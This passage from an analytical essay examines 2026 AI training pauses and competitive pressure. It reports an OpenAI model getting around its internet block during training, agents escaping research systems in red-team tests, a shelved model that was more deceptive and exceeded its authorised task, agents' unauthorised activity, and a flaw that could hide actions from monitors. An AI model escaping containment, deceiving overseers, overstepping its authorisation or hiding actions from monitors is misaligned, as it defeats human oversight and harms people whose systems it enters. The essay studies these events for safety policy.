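On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the block on its internet access during training and used a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI then stopped all tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

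OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) calls this the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Such a rule restricts kind D most, because it has to act in the real world to learn. Kind C can practise in simulated environments, and a predictor needs only stored data. A company could still record what its agents do for customers and train on the records offline.

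On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Mint explains that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off on hard tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

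OpenAI gave up some capability here for safety. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, because few businesses would want an agent that misreports its own work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault that customers didn't mind.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the models it monitors. If a predictor could do the same work safely without monitoring, it could use that much more computation per task and cost no more to run. The advantage would be smaller for Bengio's Scientist AI, which has to run its own guardrail.

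OpenAI kept releasing new models throughout this period, because a pause in training doesn't delay a model that is already finished. It released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest RL run, which was for later versions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". During the September pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models trained by similar methods (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, the day after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI advertised it as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price.

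Shelving the model meant that OpenAI's customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and Google released three models in nine days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

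OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at much lower cost. It also reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although the company had postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

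There is little sign that the pauses drove customers away. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claims 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September, but most of them would not have noticed a pause that began nine days earlier. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 can't fully explain OpenAI's flat run rate in October and November, because the model only came out in mid-November. The lack of a new flagship and competition from Anthropic may also have contributed.

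Even a large disadvantage would be hard to detect over such a short time. Suppose two companies have equal sales, and one loses ground to the other at a yearly rate of 1, the fast rate in the earlier market model. After 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two training pauses, the losing company's share would fall from 50% to about 48%. A change in prices could easily hide a loss of that size.

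### Pressure to carry on

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

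In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that falling short would reflect poorly on the company, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, which shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. But rivals can't rely on a pause that is left to the company's discretion. In the race models, companies often prefer to stop only if the others stop too, and a firm promise would have given them some assurance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also found no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time in future, partly because of market pressure, although Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed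 the August pause as a possible model for handling later safety concerns.

Some powerful people opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His example suggests that companies sometimes wait without being forced to, but also that each company wants to decide for itself when to wait. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, he and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which was voluntary, so a company that broke it to get ahead would risk little more than embarrassment.

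### Proposals to slow everyone

Anthropic distinguishes between one company putting safety ahead of speed and an industry agreeing on rules to prevent a race. Some of its leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls for more coordination. The company itself wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

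A limit on pace would apply equally to companies training predictors and companies training agents, so it would not make predictors more competitive. It could still give LawZero time to catch up, since a limit on the largest training runs would probably not affect its small first models.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to a September report by ANI.

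In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. If outside evaluators also examined how a developer had trained its model, they might accept lighter controls on a system with no reason to escape. But a goal-free system would gain nothing from the inspections if evaluators demanded the same containment for every capable model.

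Talks between the United States and China matter because an American limit would do much less if Chinese developers could ignore it. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel and dialogue could make a later agreement easier, but they don't limit what either country trains or favour any design.

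A proposal from OpenAI would do more to favour goal-free systems, perhaps unintentionally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A company that trained a model only to predict would avoid this work. Depending on the wording, a developer could also avoid the rule by selecting prompts by score, as GEPA does, even though this can produce some of the same faults as reinforcement learning. Scientist AI, however, might fall under the rule if its developers used reinforcement learning to train a component to choose tools that improve its predictions. To target goals, a law would have to take into account what the reward measures as well as which algorithm the developer used.

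Laws that made companies pay for damage would avoid that problem, because they would favour whichever system caused less harm. They would work best for break-ins like those in July, where the victim can learn who was responsible. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents as part of a review of its own models' activity. But a company that had to pay for every incident it found might not look very hard, so liability would work better alongside compulsory audits, which would make it harder for a company to avoid finding incidents.

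### A pause and a permanent choice

The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that competition prevents companies from showing any restraint. Both companies delayed valuable work, and OpenAI withdrew a model that it could have sold. But they acted mostly after their models had broken into other people's systems, when carrying on would have been embarrassing and perhaps expensive. Anthropic's freeze in April responded to earlier warnings, but like the other pauses, it was meant to make reinforcement learning work properly.

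A company that chose a goal-free design would have to give up capability before any such incident and for as long as the gap lasted. At the yearly rate of 1 used above, a company whose share of sales fell from 50% to 48% in 25 days would have about 5% after three years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has taken that risk. Both used their pauses to improve rewards, monitoring and containment, and then resumed outcome training.
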